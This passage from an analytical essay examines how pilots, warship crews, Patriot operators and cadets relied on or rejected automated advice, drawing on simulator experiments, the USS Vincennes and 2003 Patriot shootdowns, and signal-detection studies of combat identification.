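In an earlier scenario, a passenger had a heart attack over the Atlantic, and the software recommended Casablanca. Of the 32 pilots, 31 chose it, including seven of the eight who had no AI support, so choosing Casablanca is weak evidence that a pilot was following the software. Pilots whom the researchers had consulted beforehand expected to prefer Faro or Tenerife, but Casablanca was about ten minutes closer than Faro and the patient needed urgent treatment.

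Recommendations did not save more time than continuous support, because pilots had to check them. In the medical emergency, pilots with both kinds of help decided 82 seconds faster on average than those with recommendations alone, although the evidence for this difference is weak (*p* = 0.07). Many of those with both had already settled on Casablanca in case something urgent happened, and the recommendation only confirmed their choice. This preparation helped less after the engine failure, because the pilots spent several minutes securing the engine, and by then the aircraft had moved and they had to look at the airports again.

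Seventeen pilots found recommendations useful or asked for them, and eleven rejected them or found them unhelpful. Thirty said the main benefit of the tablet was having so much information in one place, which even the plain table provided. Some pilots who received recommendations changed the criteria behind them to see whether the option they preferred would rank higher. This can expose a bad assumption in the software, but a pilot can also keep adjusting the criteria until the software recommends that option.

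Each pilot in the experiment flew alone, without the colleague who would normally share the decision. Pilots might also treat such an aid differently in service. *An Examination of Pilot-Reported Trust and Response to Information Conflicts* surveyed 108 airline, corporate and private pilots. The most common conflicts concerned weather, typically between a certified instrument in the panel and an uncertified tablet application. Most pilots trusted and acted on the certified system, citing its accuracy, their training and the fact that it indicated the more hazardous situation. Pilots might therefore trust an aid on a tablet less than the pilots in the experiment did, and trust the same software more if it were built into the panel.

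### When only seconds remain

The diversion pilots took minutes to decide, and the Delft pilots did not have to choose a route within seconds. Of these experiments, only those on icing combined wrong advice with a problem that could become a stall within seconds. Wrong information did less harm than wrong commands there too, so the distinction can still matter when a decision is urgent. How much it matters depends on whether the pilot has time to work out what to do from the information.

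In the invented example below, pilots with a status display do worse when time is short because some respond too late, while those with a command display do equally well whether or not time is short.

| Pilots who respond correctly | Aid right | Aid wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Command display | 95% | 10% |
| Status display, ten seconds available | 88% | 35% |
| Status display, four seconds available | 75% | 20% |

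With ten seconds to respond, the command display is better only if the aid is right more than 78% of the time, but with four seconds that threshold drops to a third. An aid that is right 70% of the time, as in the icing experiment, should therefore show the problem when pilots have ten seconds and give a command when they have four. Pilots with four seconds will still follow most of its wrong commands, but they do better overall than pilots shown only the problem, too many of whom run out of time working out a response.

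The icing pilots also had unusually convenient evidence against a wrong display, because they could feel the shaking through the seat or controls without looking away from the instruments. A pilot who gets a collision advisory at night has no comparable evidence, so a command coordinated with the other aircraft makes more sense in that situation.

Pilots can also learn an aircraft's limits before they need to act on them. In a later NASA simulator test with 29 pilots, one group received real-time cues showing the limits within which the iced aircraft could still fly safely, and the cues reduced the number of potentially hazardous upsets. The test does not show what pilots would do if the cues were wrong.

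An evasion aid could use the same approach by showing, before any missile appears, which turns are blocked by terrain or a wingman and which missiles it was not trained on. The pilot would then already have his reasons for refusing a command when it came. But the diversion study suggests he could easily lose this advantage. In the Hamburg scenario, pilots had prepared for an emergency that required a quick landing, but their destination closed instead, and most of that preparation was useless.

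## Two opposite errors in air defence: the USS Vincennes and the Patriot batteries

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Key members of the crew believed the aircraft was an F-14 fighter descending towards them, while the ship's computers recorded it climbing steadily. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 that their computers had classified as enemy missiles. The Patriot shootdowns are often cited as cases of crews trusting a machine that was wrong, which is fairly accurate. The Vincennes is often cited as the opposite error, a crew disregarding a machine that was right. That is less accurate, because the ship's computers gave the crew no advice and one of the first mistakes came from believing an indicator.

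### Seven minutes on the Vincennes

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a system of radar, computers and missiles that can track many aircraft at once. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compared the system's data tapes with the crew's testimony, so it could often separate what the computers had recorded from what people remembered.

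Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas airport, which served both civilian and military aircraft. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. One of its guns had jammed, and the ship turned sharply at 30 knots to keep the other pointing at the boats. Books and loose equipment fell to the floor in the combat information centre, where the captain and his team worked.

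| Time (UTC) | Distance in nautical miles | Altitude on the tapes | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | 900 feet | Operator labels the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 feet | Operator reads a military code and reports a possible F-14 |
| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 feet | Ship tells headquarters it will fire at 20 miles; an officer calls out that it may be a commercial aircraft |
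| 06:52 | 20 | 10,000 feet | Captain decides not to fire yet |
| 06:53 | 16 | 11,230 feet | Reports of falling altitude begin soon afterwards |
| 06:54:05 | about 12 | about 12,400 feet | Captain turns the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | 8 | 13,500 feet | First missile hits |

The captain had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of the threat and deciding to fire, and he spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats. He held fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away because the ship had detected no radar emissions that would confirm it was an F-14. The delay gave his team about 80 more seconds to find the mistake.

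### How an airliner became an F-14

Aircraft identify themselves to a warship by transponder, using a system called identification friend or foe (IFF). Both military and civilian aircraft reply in Mode III, but only military aircraft use Mode II. Flight 655 sent Mode III code 6760 from take-off until the missiles hit it, and the manufacturer had never delivered an Airbus with Mode II.

About three minutes into the flight, the identification operator read Mode II code 1100 on an indicator beside his main display. American intelligence associated that code with Iranian F-14s. He reported a possible F-14 over an internal voice circuit, and a colleague labelled the aircraft "F-14" on the large screen. The ship's main computers never recorded a Mode II reply from the aircraft.

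The investigators traced the reading to the indicator, which picked up replies from a chosen distance and did not follow the aircraft as it moved. The operator had selected the airliner near Bandar Abbas and left the setting there for almost 90 seconds. By then the airliner had flown several miles, but the indicator could still receive a reply from a military aircraft parked at the airport. Atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far. So the operator probably read a real code correctly but assigned it to the wrong aircraft. His mistake was closer to trusting a machine too much than too little.

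The airliner was under suspicion before anyone mentioned an F-14, because the task force's instructions required ships to label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown, assumed enemy". Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, therefore doubted that the false code had changed the outcome. Without it, he argued, the aircraft would have kept that label, and the captain would have had to treat it the same way.

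That probably understates the effect of the code. Once the ship reported an F-14, the regional headquarters approved an attack on that basis, provided the ship warned the aircraft first. Headquarters had no time to verify the report, so its approval was not independent evidence that the aircraft was an F-14. An officer on the ship stood up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. The captain raised his hand to acknowledge him, but nobody pursued the suggestion.

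### The reported descent

The large screens in front of the captain showed each aircraft's position, course and speed, and operators could add a label of up to 24 characters. The screens could not show altitude in real time. The most prominent display in the room therefore showed the false identification but not the aircraft's current altitude, which was one of the readings that counted against it.

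Altitude appeared as a number on small read-outs at individual consoles. A single number doesn't show whether an aircraft is climbing, so the operator had to remember the previous one. The airliner was climbing at about 1,800 feet per minute in its last minute, so two readings taken 15 seconds apart would have differed by about 450 feet.

According to the U.S. Department of Defense investigation, the captain received correct ranges and altitudes until about 06:53:45. The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who reported on aircraft over the internal circuit, then began announcing that the altitude was falling. He repeated this in every gap in the conversation and was shouting towards the end. The captain's main adviser on air threats passed the reports on without checking them, although the read-out on his own console showed the altitude rising. The adviser later said he had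 reacted to people he had worked with and considered reliable.

The captain used command by negation, in which subordinates act on their own judgment unless the commander objects. He could object only to what he knew about, and he left the read-outs to his operators. He had also placed the adviser between himself and the ship's own air-defence coordinator to suit operations in the Gulf. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought that replacing the usual coordinator with an inexperienced officer removed a second check.

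### Expectation and the other explanations

Navy medical specialists whom the investigators consulted attributed the descent reports to "scenario fulfillment", in which someone who is sure of what is happening may reject data that doesn't fit and misperceive other data so that it does. The coordinator had several reasons to expect an attack. Intelligence had warned of one around the Fourth of July weekend, Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, the ship was already in a fight, and the aircraft kept approaching without answering. If he was certain it was an F-14 on an attack run, he may have "seen" the descent that such an attack would involve.

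This is plausible, but it could explain almost any mistake that matches what a person expects, and it does little to explain why he reported this particular descent. The investigators mentioned simpler possibilities: he read out distances that others took for altitudes, or he confused the two numbers himself. The figures fit a mix-up of this kind rather well. He reportedly described a descent of 1,000 feet per mile. An approaching aircraft's distance falls by one mile for every mile it flies, so anyone who took "eleven, ten, nine" for thousands of feet would hear exactly that rate. He also remembered the aircraft being at 10,000 feet when it was 10 miles away.

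The mix-up and the expectation of an attack could have worked together. A person can confuse two columns of numbers in a moment, and anyone who expected an attack had little reason to check again.

A third possibility is that an operator on the Vincennes looked up the airliner by its old track number and saw another aircraft's data. The Vincennes first tracked the airliner as 4474, then adopted the number 4131 from another American ship. The British destroyer HMS Manchester soon used 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away. At 06:52, an operator on the Vincennes called up 4474 for five seconds and would have seen an aircraft flying at 448 knots. Some of the crew later remembered the airliner flying at about 445 knots, but the tapes show roughly 380. The investigators ruled out a mix-up in the data link between the ships, but an operator could still have typed in the old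 number. The similar speeds may be a coincidence.

Crowe noted that three other crew members supported the coordinator's account, perhaps not independently. Their memories are weaker evidence than they seem, because several people recalled an altitude of 7,800 feet, and the aircraft passed through that height about 33 seconds after the first missile hit it, as it fell towards the sea. They had probably seen the number on their displays then and later misremembered seeing it before the launch.

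The same figures reached the public. The ship's report after the shootdown gave 7,800 feet, descending, at 445 knots. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* recounts that Crowe first announced that the aircraft had been diving from between 7,000 and 9,000 feet at more than 500 miles per hour, outside its air corridor. The investigation contradicted him on every point.

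A 1992 thesis listed in The Black Vault's *Shootdown Iran Air Flight 655 July 3 1988* criticised research on the incident for centring on stress, and examined organisational and contextual factors instead. Events aboard the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles from the Vincennes, support that wider view. The Sides was tracking the same airliner, and two of its crew took it for a civilian flight. The ship's captain judged the aircraft harmless because of its course, its lack of radar emissions, an F-14's limited ability to attack ships, and past experience. But the airliner was not flying towards the Sides, which made his decision easier, and he was not manoeuvring a ship in a gun battle.

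### Did Aegis identify an airliner?

*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says that Aegis "correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner" and that the crew rejected this identification. The 2024 brief on automation bias by Kahn and colleagues makes a similar claim, citing a 2018 article in the naval magazine *Proceedings*. If this were true, the Vincennes shootdown would be one of the deadliest known cases of people rejecting correct machine advice.

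According to the official investigation, operators assigned both of the labels that the airliner carried, "unknown, assumed enemy" and "F-14". Aegis could apply labels automatically under rules that the crew switched on, but the identification rule the investigators described for that day covered only very high aircraft flying at 1,150 knots or more. It would have labelled those aircraft "assumed enemy", and no rule the investigators described would have labelled anything an airliner. In his endorsement of the report, Crowe wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type, and that this decision was still a matter for human judgment.

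Aegis did have good data: a Mode III code, no Mode II reply, a continuous climb and a speed normal for an Airbus. The aircraft was also about 3.4 miles from the centre of a corridor that extended 10 miles to either side. The investigators concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the information in Aegis. That finding strongly supports the quality of the data, but it doesn't mean that Aegis had identified the aircraft. An F-14 could also have sent a Mode III code, climbed and used the corridor, and Crowe thought the sensors had given no clear sign that the aircraft was not an F-14.

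The people who misled the captain had misread, misattributed or failed to look at data that they did not distrust. Teaching crews to trust Aegis more might have been the remedy if the crew had refused a correct identification, but it would not address these mistakes. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported, from leaks, that the investigation blamed the operators and not the system. It was fair not to blame the radar and the computers, which worked as designed, but less fair to blame the operators, whose displays made some of these mistakes easy.

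### What the captain had to weigh

The investigators listed 16 reasons for the captain's decision to fire, most of which fitted an airliner about as well as an attacker. Both kinds of aircraft took off from Bandar Abbas, and an airliner bound for Dubai would fly towards a ship near its route. The ship detected no radar emissions, which fitted an F-14 with its radar off, but also an airliner, whose weather radar the ship was unlikely to pick up.

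The aircraft's failure to answer warnings was weaker evidence of hostility than it seemed. Crews arriving in the Gulf had been told in a briefing that commercial aircraft would not answer on the military emergency frequency, so silence there did not suggest that an aircraft was hostile. Silence on the civilian emergency frequency was more informative, because airlines had instructions to monitor it. But the investigators found that the warnings did not make clear which aircraft the ship was addressing.

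A long list of weak clues can produce far too much confidence. Ten independent clues that each favour an attack by 1.2 to 1 together raise the odds of an attack about sixfold. But if half of them fit both explanations equally and the rest repeat the same false F-14 report, the ten clues provide little more evidence than that one report.

The captain also had to weigh the risk of shooting down an airliner against the risk of letting an attack hit his ship. A year earlier, an Iraqi attack had killed 37 sailors on the USS Stark. Suppose that an attack on the Vincennes would have killed as many, that firing was certain to prevent it, and that all lives count equally. Firing at an aircraft that might carry 290 people would then save lives on average only if the chance of an attack was above 89%. If the attack would have killed 290 sailors, the threshold falls to 50%. The captain did not know how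 many people were on board, and navies don't count lives in this way. The orders for the Gulf emphasised protecting the ship. Commanders did not have to wait until someone shot at them, and according to one instruction, the Navy did not intend "to absorb a first attack".

The investigators concluded that the captain had acted prudently on what he knew. That may well be right, but it is little evidence in favour of the arrangement he relied on, because his information was wrong on the points most likely to persuade him.

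### Better displays for naval crews

The Los Angeles Times article *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci expected psychological testing of operators and changes to the Aegis displays. Crowe wanted the large screens to show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. He also wanted crucial information separated from the rest, so that commanders would not have to look back and forth between displays.

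The Navy then funded a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). Kahn and colleagues note that its work pointed to the design of the Aegis interface and to human tendencies such as confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence that fits existing beliefs. Jeffrey Morrison and three colleagues on the programme built a prototype aid that plotted each contact's past altitude and distance and set out the evidence for and against treating it as a threat.

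They tested the aid with eight experienced Navy teams in simulated encounters. Teams using it recognised more of the critical contacts early, took more defensive actions against imminent threats and needed fewer messages to clarify the situation. The altitude plot directly addresses the Vincennes crew's error, since a rising line is harder to misread than a changing number. But a crew can take more defensive actions and still fire at the wrong aircraft. Eight teams are also too few to measure the rate of a mistake as rare as shooting down an airliner.

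### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is the US Army's main air-defence missile system. Its computer classifies radar tracks as aircraft or particular kinds of missile. In semi-automatic mode, it selects threatening targets but fires only when an operator tells it to. In automatic mode, it fires at any target that meets set criteria unless an operator stops it.

On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from a mission, killing both crew members. According to the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 accident summary, the battery's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The battery sent the aircraft an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal and received no reply, probably because of a fault in the Tornado's equipment. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.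 They believed a missile was heading for their own radar, and they had poor communications with other units that might have recognised the aircraft.

The summary criticised the classification criteria as too broad, because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. It also found that training had concentrated on generic threats rather than on threats specific to Iraq or on recognising false alarms. It concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its flight path changed.

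On 2 April, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, this time after the system reported a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst and former soldier, describes the sequence in his 2018 book *Army of None*. The battery was in automatic mode, but its launchers were on standby, which kept them from firing. When a missile track appeared, a superior ordered the crew to bring the launchers to "ready", and the system fired once they did.

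### Following advice or failing to stop it

The Patriot operators who shot down the Tornado followed wrong advice. This was an error of commission, because their missile would not have launched without their action. It is less clear whether it was also automation bias, because they had no radio contact with the pilot, no view of the aircraft and no IFF reply. The best evidence against the system's classification of the aircraft as a missile was general knowledge about how likely Iraq was to have fired such a missile.

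According to Scharre, the Patriot crew that shot down the F/A-18 never had to approve a shot at that target. The system was in automatic mode but could not fire while its launchers were on standby. After a single order took them off standby, it would fire on its own. The crew could still have stopped it, but only if someone had realised in the remaining seconds both that the track was false and that the system was about to launch.

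In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine ballistic missile attacks in the campaign. If the system had mistaken only one flight in 20,000 for a ballistic missile, it would have produced about two false missile reports alongside nine real ones, so nearly one report in five would have been false. For a type of missile the enemy does not have, every report is false, however rarely the computer makes the mistake. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) point out in *A Stable Nuclear Future* that systems that follow fixed rules often work well in predictable settings and poorly in novel ones. A sky full of friendly aircraft was a different setting from the missile attacks that had shaped Patriot's reputation in the 1991 Gulf War.

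An invented example shows what a veto can achieve when time is short. Suppose operators can check only 30 of every 100 classifications, and that checking exposes half of the errors among those 30 and never leads operators to reject a real missile.

| Arrangement | Friendly aircraft shot down, if all 100 are friendly | Missiles left alone, if all 100 are real |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic, operators may stop a launch | 85 | 0 |
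| Semi-automatic, operators fire when they cannot check | 85 | 0 |
| Semi-automatic, operators hold fire when they cannot check | 15 | 70 |

The first two arrangements give the same results, although the second requires a human decision for every launch. The second differs from the third in what operators do by habit when they have no time to think.

With nine real missiles and two false reports, holding fire would save 1.4 aircraft on average but let about six more missiles through, which could kill far more people than the aircraft carried. The Army therefore had a sensible reason to want quick launches against ballistic missiles. That reason is much weaker for anti-radiation missiles if the enemy is unlikely to have any. A commander could set a different default for each kind of threat before the war starts.

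### Where the default comes from

Kahn and colleagues compare Patriot with Aegis to show how much an organisation can shape what its operators do. The two systems offer almost the same choices, from manual identification to launches without human input. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, on the grounds that operators have very little time to decide about ballistic missiles. Critics said the training emphasised rote drills over judgment.

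Patriot also had a reputation for success in the 1991 war. The brief says operators came to favour "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". It cites the British accident summary and John Hawley, who studied Patriot crews for the US Army. Hawley concluded that a semi-automatic system is effectively fully automatic if its operators lack adequate training, which matches the second row of the table.

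The Navy, by contrast, chose to give people a larger role in these decisions. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify a contact, and they can do the work by hand even when the system could do it for them. Training material warned them that IFF equipment might fail. Kahn and colleagues conclude that giving people a larger role does not remove the risk either, since an Aegis crew shot down Flight 655.

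The Vincennes fits this comparison only in part. Human control did not prevent the disaster, but the case does not show that scepticism towards the machine caused it. The comparison also combines two defaults that can vary separately. One is the label a contact keeps when nobody can identify it, and the other is what the weapon does when nobody acts.

| | If nobody can establish the identity | If nobody acts |
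|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | Aircraft from Iran remains an assumed enemy | No launch |
| Patriot, semi-automatic | The computer's classification stands | No launch |
| Patriot, automatic | The computer's classification stands | Launch, if the target meets the criteria |

The Navy's procedure called for caution before launching but not before deciding that an aircraft was hostile. The Vincennes crew needed proof that the aircraft was civilian, and Crowe wrote that "the proof never came". General Crist ordered that the instruction to label everything from Iran an assumed enemy be corrected. Yet a 1991 Navy training manual quoted by Kahn and colleagues still told officers to assume that a contact was an enemy if time was short and it had not given the correct IFF reply. Neither an airliner nor a fighter with a broken transponder can give the encrypted reply of a friendly military aircraft.

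An instruction to assume the worst also weakens a human veto. Whoever has the authority to refuse must find a positive reason in the few seconds when everyone else is preparing to fire. On the Vincennes, one officer suggested that the aircraft was an airliner with more than two minutes left. If the procedure had required someone to read out the altitude twice before launch, his suggestion might have led to a 15-second check.

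People in charge of identifying aircraft on warships still make such mistakes. On 22 December 2024, the USS Gettysburg, another Aegis cruiser, shot down an F/A-18 from the aircraft carrier it was protecting in the Red Sea. Both crew members ejected and survived. In a report released about a year later, Navy investigators found that the ship's crew had mistaken the returning jet for an anti-ship missile, much as the Tornado had been mistaken for a missile on its way home. They attributed the error partly to a lack of training with the rest of the carrier's group.

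## Friend or enemy in ten seconds: experiments on aircraft identification

Experiments can measure how often people accept a wrong identification from a machine, which reports on shootdowns can't. For *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn and colleagues had 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, identify aircraft in May 2025 with advice that was sometimes wrong. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public. Wrong AI advice misled the cadets about half as often as the public. Both groups reportedly rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, but that figure almost certainly includes people who had agreed with the advice from the start.

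### Ten aircraft and a second opinion

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. They practised on five aircraft without a time limit and learned after each one whether they were right. Then they saw ten more, five easier and five harder, and had 10 or 7 seconds to give a first answer. The harder pictures completely hid one of the three features, so participants could not always confirm the answer by eye.

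Next, a "team member" called the aircraft friendly or hostile. This was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, described as either having "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task or "still undergoing testing". Participants saw a reminder of their first answer, which they could keep or change. In about one round in nine, they got no advice and could not change their answer.

The experimenters chose at random whether the advice was right, so it was right about half the time, no matter how well tested the adviser was said to be. With only two possible answers, such advice is useless, and anyone who could do better than a coin toss should have ignored it. But participants got no feedback after the practice rounds, so they couldn't find this out, and believing an adviser described as well tested was reasonable given what they knew.

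### What experience with AI changed

The 702 members of the public came from an earlier run of the same experiment, in which Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia, Japan and Sweden. For the comparison with West Point, Kahn and colleagues kept only people aged 25 or under who had attended university.

In the full sample, Horowitz and Kahn combined people's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it into one index. They estimated that people at the bottom of the index changed their answer after AI advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with some background and 16% for those at the top. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. They think novices are slightly averse to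 AI, people with some background trust it too much, and those with the most background come closest to trusting it appropriately.

The switching rates alone can't establish that, because they count changes to right and wrong answers alike. A fall from 25% to 16% could reflect better judgment or just more stubbornness. The results for people who did poorly during practice are better evidence. When they changed an answer on an algorithm's advice, the change was an improvement about 50% of the time among those with the least AI background and nearly 70% among those with the most. That measure leaves out the answers people kept, so those with more AI background may also have refused more good advice. The top of the index also represents few people, since only 25 of roughly 9,000 answered both AI quiz questions completely correctly.

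### How often wrong advice misled the cadets

Kahn and colleagues looked for automation bias only in the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture. Cadets changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 20 of 516 trials (3.9%), and members of the public did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%). After regression adjustment for age, sex, practice scores, AI background and attitudes to AI, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

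The second pair of rates is about twice as high, mainly because it covers only trials in which the AI was wrong. The first pair also includes trials in which the AI was right and could not mislead anyone. If the AI was wrong in half the trials, it misled cadets in 20 of 258 (7.8%) and the public in 143 of 796 (18.0%), almost the same as the regression estimates. The higher rates are therefore the better measure of how often wrong advice misleads people. Their 95% confidence intervals, 4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the public, do not overlap, although the cadets' rate is based on only 20 mistakes.

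Cadets also paid attention to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answer in 8.5% of trials when it had supposedly been tested extensively and in 4.6% when it had not. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference (6.5% against 6.1%). In the matched public sample, neither testing nor the type of adviser had a significant effect. Spain and Bliss (2009), in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, similarly varied whether 41 people got target-detection advice from an "expert" or a "novice" aid. Participants were more willing to comply with an expert aid that was highly confident.

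The cadets' switching percentages are uncertain for another reason. Kahn and colleagues' summary tables show that cadets changed their answer in 14% of trials with advice and the public in 23%, but the comparison between kinds of adviser gives overall rates of 6.5% and 11.6%. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The lower rates are close to half the higher ones, possibly because the later calculation counted only changes in one direction, such as changes towards wrong advice, but that is a guess. Cadets switched about 60% as often as the public in either set, so the comparison between the groups still holds, but the 8.5% and 4.6% are more useful as a ratio than as absolute rates.

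### The 45% who supposedly rejected good advice

Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of their trials and the public in 45.1% of theirs, which they call "algorithm aversion". They conclude that people were far more likely to reject correct advice than to accept wrong advice, and that whatever protected the cadets from automation bias did not reduce their algorithm aversion. The number of trials makes both conclusions doubtful.

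| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice, expected from the design | 524 | 1,560 |
| Trials in the analysis | 516 | 1,592 |
| Trials with right advice, if that was half | 258 | 796 |
| Trials counted as algorithm aversion | 229 | 718 |
| Aversion as a share of trials with right advice | 89% | 90% |

The analysis seems to include nearly every easier round with AI advice, including those where the advice agreed with the participant. Kahn and colleagues describe selecting only rounds where the advice contradicted the participant, but that would have removed about half of them, since random advice contradicts half of all answers.

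A person can reject correct advice only if their first answer was wrong. For all 229 trials to be real rejections, the cadets' first answers would have had to be wrong in at least 89% of the trials with correct advice. But they were right 77% of the time in practice, and guessing would have made them right half the time. The count must therefore include many trials in which a cadet gave the correct answer, got the same answer from the AI and kept it.

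This also explains why the two groups look so similar. About half of all advice was correct, and most people in both groups kept their answers, so both figures had to be a little under 50%. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer, but it also can't separate distrust from agreement. They don't report the number of disagreements in the text or appendix, so the true rate of rejection is unknown. If the cadets were as accurate in the easier rounds as in practice, they had only about 60 chances to reject correct advice from an AI.

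The result for wrong advice is more reliable, because anyone who switched to a wrong answer must first have disagreed with it. If participants were as accurate as in practice, cadets would have started with the right answer in about 199 of their 258 trials with wrong advice, and the public in about 414 of 796. Cadets would then have given up a right answer about 10% of the time, and the public about 35%. These rough estimates suggest that the 3.9% and 9.0% understate the difference between the groups.

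### Why the cadets did better

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI made the cadets better calibrated, though they say they cannot prove it. A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising the aircraft. The public scored 52% during practice, barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing should accept some advice that a person who is right 77% of the time should refuse, so both groups may have behaved sensibly given their skill at the task.

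The difference remained after the regression adjusted for practice scores. But a practice score based on five aircraft is a crude measure of skill. Someone who is right 77% of the time has about a one in three chance of identifying three or fewer of the five correctly, so the adjustment probably removed only part of the effect of skill.

The cadets scored much higher on the AI index, but in the regression neither that index nor attitudes to AI predicted who followed wrong advice. This weakens knowledge of AI as an explanation. Other differences could also matter. The public answered in 2022, before chatbots were in common use. The cadets all studied at one American institution, 72% of them were men, and they received a small amount of course credit for taking part. To show that training was responsible, researchers would have to train some cadets chosen at random and compare them with the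 untrained rest.

It was sensible for the cadets to respond to a claim that an adviser had been extensively tested, but that adviser was no more accurate than the other one. The experiment therefore shows that cadets took a relevant description into account, but it can't show whether their trust would follow an adviser's real accuracy.

### What the task left out

No lives were at risk in this experiment and neither mistake carried a stated penalty, so participants had no reason to demand more evidence for one answer than for the other, though an air-defence officer might.

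The cadets also gave an answer before they saw any advice. A Patriot operator sees the computer's classification first and may never form an opinion of his own. People are probably more reluctant to change an answer they have already given, so the same cadets might follow wrong advice more often if it came first. The time limit applied to the first answer, and Kahn and colleagues describe none for the second, so the cadets were apparently under time pressure while they looked at the aircraft but not while they weighed the advice.

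Errors of omission could not occur in this experiment, because participants who received no advice had no chance to reconsider. The results therefore offer little evidence about how operators respond when a console gives no warning of an approaching missile. Participants also could not learn from an adviser's mistakes, because nobody told them the right answers. The cadets were students of about 22, and Kahn and colleagues recommend repeating the experiment with non-commissioned officers and with officers later in their careers.

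### When "unknown" may mean a friend

Canadian researchers had already studied a similar decision on the ground, using a measure that separates people's skill from their use of the aid. Bryant (2009), in *Combat Identification (15au)*, summarises three of these experiments, by Wang, Jamieson, Hollands and Neyedli. Participants used a simulated rifle-mounted device that sends a laser signal to a soldier in its sights. If the soldier's helmet carries a working transponder, it replies that he is a friend. Without a reply, the device reports him as unknown, and he may be an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder has failed.

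How far should a soldier rely on "unknown"? The researchers answered with signal detection theory. They recorded how often a participant shot enemies (the hit rate *H*) and how often he shot friends (the false alarm rate *F*). Together these give his sensitivity *d′*, which is how well he tells the two apart, and his response bias *β*, which is how strongly the evidence must favour "enemy" before he shoots. In the standard model,

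ln *β* = ½[*z*(*F*)² − *z*(*H*)²]

where *z* converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. The best possible bias after an "unknown" reply is

*β*\* = (chance of a friend / chance of an enemy) × (cost of shooting a friend / cost of sparing an enemy)

A participant whose *β* is above this value is too reluctant to shoot and relies too little on the reply. A participant whose *β* is below it relies too much on the reply.

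Suppose half of the soldiers he meets are enemies, the other half are friends, and one friend in four has a broken transponder. Then 80% of unknown soldiers are enemies. If both mistakes are equally bad, *β*\* is 0.25. Three participants who can see equally well (*d′* = 1.9) might act as follows when the reply is "unknown":

| Use of the reply | Enemies shot | Friends shot | *β* | Right decisions |
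|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 83% | 17% | 1 | 83% |
| Relies on it as much as he should | 95% | 41% | 0.25 | 88% |
| Relies on it too much | 99% | 67% | 0.07 | 86% |

A participant's reliance can count as appropriate even when he shoots 41% of the friends whose transponders have failed, because this analysis treats shooting a friend and sparing an enemy as equally bad. If shooting a friend is instead four times as bad, *β*\* rises to 1, and the participant who ignores the reply is right to do so. Researchers can diagnose overreliance only after someone has decided how bad each mistake is.

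The measure would also help interpret the West Point results. A group may follow wrong advice less often because it sees the aircraft better or because it gives the adviser less weight, and the rate of mistakes alone doesn't show which.

### Telling people how reliable the aid is

In the first Canadian experiment, participants had difficulty estimating the aid's reliability. When the experimenters told them how reliable it was, their trust and reliance became appropriate. Participants who thought the aid more reliable tended to trust it more, and those who trusted it more tended to rely on it more, but beliefs about its reliability were not strongly related to reliance. Bryant concludes that trust links these beliefs to reliance, although correlations alone can't establish that.

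In the second experiment, changing how the aid was activated and what form its reply took affected participants' trust in the aid but generally not their reliance on it. The third experiment tested ways to display the aid's reliability. Participants told friends from enemies better when a symbol faded as reliability dropped, and they relied on the aid more appropriately when the display combined the reliability with the identification instead of showing them separately.

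As with missile warnings, a stated reliability can become outdated when conditions change. If only one soldier in ten is an enemy and the share of broken transponders stays the same, the proportion of unknown soldiers who are enemies falls from 80% to 31%. A soldier who remembers the old figure will then shoot too readily.

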